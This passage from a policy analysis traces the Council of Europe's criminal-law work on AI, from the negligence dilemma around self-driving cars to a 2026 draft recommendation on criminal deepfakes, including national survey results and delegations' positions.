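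The dilemma also depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. Anyone can predict that some self-driving cars will hit people, even though no engineer can predict that a particular car will fail to detect a particular sled. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, foreseeability is no longer much of an obstacle for the prosecution, and the case depends on whether the risk was acceptable.

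The paper offers the concept of "socially acceptable risk". Its example is a useful chatbot that gives a wrong and possibly defamatory answer once in 10,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that would mean a hundred wrong answers daily, so a legislator would have to consider the number of victims and the gravity of the harm as well as the error rate. States had disagreed about socially accepted risk in their answers to the CDPC's questionnaire in 2019, and the paper does not explain how they might now agree.

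A test based on the state of the art would also leave much of the original "responsibility gap" open. If everyone involved had met the standards and controlled the risk reasonably, no one would be convicted over a death. The paper seems to treat this as acceptable in return for using the technology. The test also gives considerable power to whoever writes the standards, which is a risk because a whole industry may test its products badly. The separate requirement of reasonable risk control offers some protection.

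The paper says little about companies, although it acknowledges that they, rather than individuals, typically produce AI systems. It treats corporate criminal liability as an old debate with nothing specific to AI. In 2020, however, the CDPC's working group had identified a problem specific to AI, the lack of a human wrongdoer. This problem is less serious under the paper's own answer to the dilemma, which is to look for human carelessness in design, testing or supervision.

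### Punishing breaches of the treaty

The suggestion that states might punish breaches of the Framework Convention revives an idea that CDPC-AICL had set aside in June 2022. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez do not discuss that decision. One possible reason for it was that the treaty did not yet exist, which was no longer the case. But the final text makes the other difficulties with the idea easier to see.

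The treaty binds states, so companies have duties only where national law creates them. If a developer trains a recruitment system on discriminatory data and no national law forbids it, the state may have failed in its duty under Article 10, on equality, but the developer has broken no rule. An official who buys the system for a ministry has broken no rule either, even though states must apply the treaty to public authorities.

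Duties in national law would also vary. If Norway and Ukraine both ratified the treaty on the terms of their present declarations, the treaty's principles would apply to a Norwegian developer in some form, while a Ukrainian one might face only voluntary measures. An offence of breaching the treaty would then mean different things in the two countries, although the paper had expressed hope for a harmonised approach.

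Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the rule against punishment without law, is a further obstacle. The paper invokes it as a principle for all new legislation but does not test this suggestion against it. The Framework Convention's principles are intentionally written "at a high level of generality". Article 8 of the Framework Convention requires "adequate" transparency, "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Article 12, on reliability, is the nearest equivalent to the safety and robustness duties that the 2022 draft would have enforced. It calls for states to take measures "as appropriate", which "could include" requirements on quality and security. A manager who refuses to recall a dangerous car could not tell from this wording whether the refusal is a crime.

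The paper's examples have the same weakness. One is non-discrimination in the use of training data. The treaty's explanatory report lists developers' unconscious stereotypes among the sources of bias, so an offence that merely copied the treaty might apply to people who did not know they were doing wrong. Another is respect for copyright, on which the treaty has no provision. The explanatory report says only that transparency could help copyright holders enforce their rights. Privacy has its own article, but most of the states that negotiated the treaty already have data-protection laws.

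The research exemption further complicates the paper's suggestion, which would cover systems "trained" in breach of the treaty. Training usually takes place before a system is available for use, when the treaty mostly does not apply. Once the developer releases the system, the drafters expect its design and development to comply in principle. The same work could therefore fall outside the treaty when the developer did it and count as a breach later. A legislature could avoid retroactive punishment by making the release of the system the offence.

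A narrower offence, which the paper also suggests, is more promising. It could cover producing, importing, supplying or using an AI system that national or European law prohibits. Such a ban can apply directly to people and companies, and they can find out in advance what it forbids. Similarly, a state could require manufacturers to report a known defect within a fixed time and punish those who deliberately fail to do so.

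But a state could pass either law without the Framework Convention. The treaty would provide a definition of AI and a general aim, but national law would still have to define the elements of the crime. If the CDPC wanted the same offences everywhere, it would have to write the list of duties itself, and several delegates had found the chapter of offences too broad in 2022. The treaty also does not bind any state until it enters into force.

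### The option of no new law

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also consider that states might pass no new law. Courts would then continue to apply existing statutes and case law on people who use machines carelessly, much of it about defective products. Even so, they write, states must protect human rights, ensure accountability and safeguard privacy under Articles 4, 9 and 11. Article 1 lets states meet those duties with existing measures of almost any kind, so effective civil and administrative law would probably be enough. The treaty therefore offers little support for the argument that states must create new crimes, which has to rest on gaps in national law or on the needs of cross-border investigations.

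Cross-border investigations provide the better argument. States often help a foreign prosecutor only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a condition known as dual criminality. If one state punishes the making of sexual deepfakes and its neighbour does not, the neighbour may refuse to hand over evidence. The paper aims for a common minimum of criminal liability that would make such help easier, and raises the idea of a list of offences for which states would no longer check for dual criminality. A recommendation, the form CDPC-AICL had preferred in 2022, could encourage states to adopt matching offences but could not oblige them to drop that check.

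The paper ends its discussion of possible offences with three candidates: adapted homicide and injury laws for accidents such as those involving self-driving cars, new provisions on privacy violations through spyware and hacking tools, and new provisions on deepfakes. States could agree on deepfake provisions without first solving the negligence dilemma, because a person who makes a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent normally does so intentionally.

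## From a general instrument to a recommendation on deepfakes, mid-2025 to December 2026

The CDPC did not finish its instrument by the end of 2025. According to the Council of Europe, CDPC-AICL's work had been "stalled for several years" while the group waited for the Framework Convention. In June 2025 the Council of Europe also attributed the postponed deadline to a shortage of staff and money and to parallel criminal-law negotiations in the European Union. The CDPC now has until the end of 2027.

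### The 2025 questionnaire

At the same June plenary the CDPC approved a new questionnaire, which its secretariat had written with Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez. In the draft, unlike in 2019, the Council of Europe asked whether states saw a need for a "Convention on AI and Crimes", similar to the Budapest Convention, to define and criminalise acts that people commit with the help of AI systems. It also asked whether states needed new offences for AI built for crime or for supplying prohibited AI systems, and special measures for the negligence dilemma.

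Fewer states replied than in 2019, when 36 did. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 19 September, contains 24 replies. The Council of Europe counted 27 in November, when the CDPC asked the remaining states to reply, and 28 by March 2026.

Belgium saw serious gaps in its law but was not convinced that it needed a treaty. It reported that a user's liability is uncertain unless the user has either full control of the AI system or none. The more people help to build a system, the harder it is to say which of them is responsible, and a system that keeps changing makes harm harder to foresee. Belgium expected most intentional offences to go unpunished unless somebody had used or programmed the system expressly to commit them. It nevertheless wanted no new offences for the time being and thought a convention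 "not necessarily" needed, because an AI system cannot be guilty and a court cannot usefully punish it. This objection is weak, since the proposed convention would have punished people. Belgium also acknowledged that specific offences in a convention would remove some of the difficulty of applying ordinary ones.

Bosnia and Herzegovina described its legislation as outdated on new forms of digital crime and not fully in line with the Budapest Convention or the Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on the sexual abuse of children. A state in that position could close many of its gaps by implementing existing treaties.

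### The choice of deepfakes

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez turned the replies into a mapping study. Peralta Gutiérrez's later *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (2026) gives the study's main figures. Half of the states that replied had court cases or investigations to report involving crimes committed with AI or with its help. Almost 80 per cent of the reported offences involved sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

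These figures are good evidence that sexual images are the AI crime prosecutors now meet most often, but much weaker evidence that unintended harm, the CDPC's older subject, had become less important. The draft questionnaire asked for cases of crimes "committed or facilitated by artificial intelligence", which naturally describes a faked image but not a car crash. Three of its questions mentioned sexual deepfakes, and only one dealt with the negligence dilemma.

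In November 2025 the CDPC asked CDPC-AICL to examine the core legal issues of AI and criminal liability, assess whether a common instrument was needed, and prepare a report for the June 2026 plenary. The group met on 18 December and elected Stefano Filetti, a member of the CDPC's bureau, as its president. According to the Council of Europe, the delegations concluded that a general legal instrument on AI in criminal law was impossible because the subject was too broad. The secretariat proposed concentrating on deepfakes, the issue that worried states most, and the group agreed.

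Accounts differ on how united the delegations were. The secretariat's January 2026 questionnaire referred to a "unanimously agreed focus on deepfakes", while Peralta Gutiérrez writes that a majority had identified the topic as a priority. The United Kingdom objected that the questionnaire did not reflect a consensus. It said that at the December meeting some delegations had wanted to include scams and fraud, others had wanted to explore broader topics for a non-binding text, and a third group had preferred a narrower subject or no instrument at all.

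The secretariat also wanted a legal practitioner for the next phase, so it kept Peralta Gutiérrez, a judge, as its only adviser, and Gless left the project. The project dropped the negligence dilemma at the same time. Gless had done most to analyse that dilemma, but a text on malicious deepfakes did not need to address it.

### The January 2026 survey

Sixteen of the 19 national delegations in CDPC-AICL answered the January questionnaire. Twelve supported an international instrument on deepfakes and criminal law, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one, and two did not answer that question. Peralta Gutiérrez reasonably calls the results "highly representative" of the working group, but they are less representative of the Council of Europe, since the supporters make up only about a quarter of its members.

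The number of delegations that wanted an instrument to deal with deepfakes varied by use, as the table shows. Where the discussion paper gives no exact number in its text, the table repeats the paper's wording. The other delegations gave conditional or undecided answers, or did not answer.

| Use of deepfakes | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without the consent of the person shown | "strong majority" | 2 |
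| Child sexual abuse material, including simulated minors | "large majority" | 2 |
| Child grooming or human trafficking | 10 | 4 |
| Fraud, impersonation and identity misuse | 10 | 3 |
| Fabricated evidence in criminal proceedings | 10 | 4 |
| Serious harm to a person's honour, reputation or image | 8 | "several" |
| Misleading the public in ways that seriously affect democracy, public order or security | 8 | 3 |

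The last two subjects raise free-speech problems. One delegation thought both were too broad for an international criminal-law text. Another wanted a clearer distinction between harm to elections and harm to public order before it took a position.

Delegations could choose more than one form for the instrument. Eleven named a recommendation, four an additional protocol to an existing convention, and three a convention. Slovenia was open to all three. France would accept provisions on fabricated evidence only in a non-binding text, and Sweden wanted more analysis of whether any instrument was needed.

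Ten delegations wanted the instrument to cover criminal liability, but only seven wanted provisions on international cooperation, and seven chose digital evidence and jurisdiction. Cooperation over evidence had been the best argument for an international text in 2020, but fewer than half of the delegations that replied wanted the instrument to cover it. The new protocol to the Budapest Convention and the preference for a non-binding text may help explain this.

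### Does existing law leave a gap?

Nine of the sixteen delegations thought existing international instruments covered criminal deepfakes at least "to some extent", and only two thought they did not cover them at all. Several wanted someone to identify the gaps before the group began drafting.

The United Kingdom saw no need for an instrument, pointing to the Framework Convention (which it has signed), the Budapest Convention, and a new recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. The Framework Convention gives this position little support because it defines no crimes. The Budapest Convention gives it more, since it requires its parties to punish computer-related fraud and forgery. Germany also voted against an instrument, but the discussion paper records no reason.

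The Netherlands saw room mainly for a recommendation, mainly because its criminal offences are technology-neutral. They apply to what the offender did, regardless of how an image or a voice was produced. In a case from 2024, for example, an employee of the British engineering company Arup joined a video conference in which AI-generated copies of senior executives asked for urgent transfers. The company lost more than $25 million. Whoever arranged the call deceived somebody to get money, which is fraud under ordinary law. The difficulty is finding the culprits and recovering the money, and a special offence of deepfake fraud would not help with either. The Dutch delegation added that its "no" to a topic sometimes meant only that somebody first had to show what existing treaties already covered, not that the instrument should leave the topic out.

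Norway had not identified an urgent need for a new text and was mainly concerned about duplication. It considered deepfakes suitable for a recommendation but too narrow a subject for a convention, and it expected a binding text to take a long time to enter into force. It suggested starting with deepfakes and adding other topics later if necessary.

The case for a new text is strongest on synthetic sexual images. Danish police identified a person selling AI-generated child abuse images by subscription and found tens of thousands of the images. Some national laws' definitions of such material presuppose a real child, so a seller of wholly artificial images might escape conviction there. Article 9 of the Budapest Convention already covers realistic images of minors, but states may opt out of that part, and a recommendation could encourage them not to.

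The Almendralejo case from Spain is less clear evidence of a gap in the law. Minors used an AI application to "undress" photographs of girls from social media and shared the results in messaging groups. It was uncertain whether synthetic nudes counted as pornography under the definitions then in force, and a clearer definition would have made the prosecution easier, but the courts still convicted the minors under existing law.

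In the discussion paper, Peralta Gutiérrez takes the definition of a deepfake from the EU's AI Act, under which a deepfake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events. An image of an invented child may resemble no existing person and so fall outside this definition. The paper therefore proposes a separate definition of "digital child sexual abuse material", which the drafters would have to reconcile with the definitions in the Budapest and Lanzarote Conventions.

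Supporters could also point to the risk of fake evidence in court. In a housing dispute in California, a judge recognised that a party had submitted a video made with generative AI. Similar fakes could give a suspect a false alibi or discredit a witness, and Ukraine warned that they could serve as invented evidence of war crimes. Legal systems generally already punish the fabrication of evidence, whatever the tool, but judges and defence lawyers lack a reliable way to detect it. Training, forensic laboratories and rules on disclosure would help more than a new crime, and a recommendation can promote all three.

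National laws on deepfakes also differ, which can obstruct cooperation where states require dual criminality. In 2024, Latvia made it an offence to use deepfakes to influence elections. South Korea punishes possessing sexual deepfakes as well as distributing them, and Peru treats the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance in certain crimes. Other states rely on general offences. These differences do not always prevent cooperation, because two states may punish the same conduct under different names.

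The AI Act requires people who use AI systems professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with some exceptions, and breaches can lead to administrative penalties. As Peralta Gutiérrez points out, it creates no criminal liability and does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, a limit that Belgium had also noted in 2025. The pupils of Almendralejo would probably have been outside its scope. But the Act mainly regulates products on the market and leaves the punishment of individuals to national criminal codes. Its limits are therefore an argument for an international text only where those codes are inadequate.

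### Coordination and overlap

The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) require CDNET, which replaced the CAI on 1 January 2026, to coordinate its work with committees that deal with digital technology in their own fields, give them guidance and help them resolve problems. CDNET must also take stock of everything the Council of Europe's committees are doing on AI. This inventory is due by 31 December 2027, the same day as the CDPC's deadline, so it may come too late to prevent duplication in the deepfake text.

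At its first plenary in April 2026, CDNET named İlayda Süer of Türkiye as its representative to the CDPC, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The secretariat also described an internal group that collects information about other committees' projects. In June the CDPC welcomed CDNET's offer of support. This arrangement is more formal than in 2022, when most contact went through one official. However, neither committee's records mention any CDNET contribution to the deepfake text.

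The CDPC had already told its working group in November 2025 to liaise with the T-CY, which has its own working group on AI, and with a new subcommittee on foreign information manipulation and interference (PC-FIMI). PC-FIMI deals with foreign efforts to mislead the public, including disinformation during elections. These efforts can use deepfakes, such as the well-known fake video of President Zelensky calling on Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

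Kristian Bartholin, who had linked the CDPC with CAHAI and the CAI, was the subcommittee's secretary. Its experts met four times between January and March 2026 and concluded that a legal instrument was feasible, but could not agree on its form or on whether to criminalise any of the conduct. In May the Committee of Ministers asked the Secretary General for proposals to negotiate an instrument, possibly a framework convention. At the CDPC's June plenary, Austria supported a binding text. Germany wanted a recommendation with no criminal offences, and France said a text with a criminal component should be a recommendation.

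Gianluca Esposito, the Council of Europe's director general for human rights and the rule of law, told the same plenary that the CDPC would not oversee the new instrument and that the instrument would have no criminal-law scope "at this stage". This reduces the risk that two committees will write competing offences. It also leaves any new offences for political deepfakes to the CDPC, whose delegations are divided about them, so neither text is likely to recommend specific ones for now.

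The overlap with the recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls is greater. The CDPC approved the draft jointly with the Gender Equality Commission in November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 4 March 2026. It concerns the accountability of offenders, technology companies and internet intermediaries under criminal, civil and administrative law. In the 2025 draft questionnaire, the CDPC's secretariat had listed deepfakes made for sexual exploitation as an example of technology-facilitated violence. The working group's delegations agreed most readily on sexual deepfakes, but the Council of Europe had just issued guidance on that subject. A separate text can still add guidance on male victims, wholly synthetic images, fraud and evidence.

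### The draft recommendation

CDPC-AICL met online on 20 February 2026. It approved the final mapping study, confirmed by a majority that it would write a recommendation, and agreed on a provisional structure. Peralta Gutiérrez's outline for the meeting covers the intentional creation, distribution or use of synthetic content that "facilitates or constitutes" a crime. It leaves out legitimate art, satire, journalism and research.

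The proposed wording is weaker on topics where the delegations agree less. The outline encourages states to *ensure* that their criminal law adequately covers sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. On fraud, it only encourages them to review their legislation. On grooming and threats to democracy, it invites them to examine whether their existing offences are sufficient. A state could follow most of this advice by reviewing its criminal code without changing it. The outline also provides for a later assessment of whether binding standards are necessary.

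At the February meeting the United Kingdom asked whether the CDPC's mandate for an instrument on AI and criminal liability was still valid. The bureau decided in March that the mandate did not need to be reconsidered. One member nevertheless wanted more work on the scope and rationale of the text, and another urged caution about foreign information manipulation and defamation. The mandate is broad enough to include deepfakes, but a text limited to that one use of AI would leave out most of what the mandate covers.

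The secretariat and Peralta Gutiérrez then wrote a first version, or "zero draft", which the group discussed online on 22 May. Eight delegations and other contributors had sent written comments. The group kept the word "deepfakes" in the title and extended the scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones. This could cover pictures that show nudity or a private situation but no sexual act, depending on how the final text defines "intimate". The preamble would mention the disproportionate effect of deepfakes on women and girls. The group also refined the provisions on sentencing and possession.

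The secretariat was to send out a revised draft at least four weeks before the working group's next meeting in October, where the delegations planned to go through it section by section. The CDPC's next plenary was scheduled for 24 to 26 November. The public record of the draft stops in June 2026. In mid-November the Council of Europe's criminal-law news page reported the October signing of a treaty on criminal assets, but not the working group's meeting that month, and no decision from the November plenary has become public. In July 2026 the project's own web page, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, listed no meeting after June 2022 and still described an instrument focused on automated driving.
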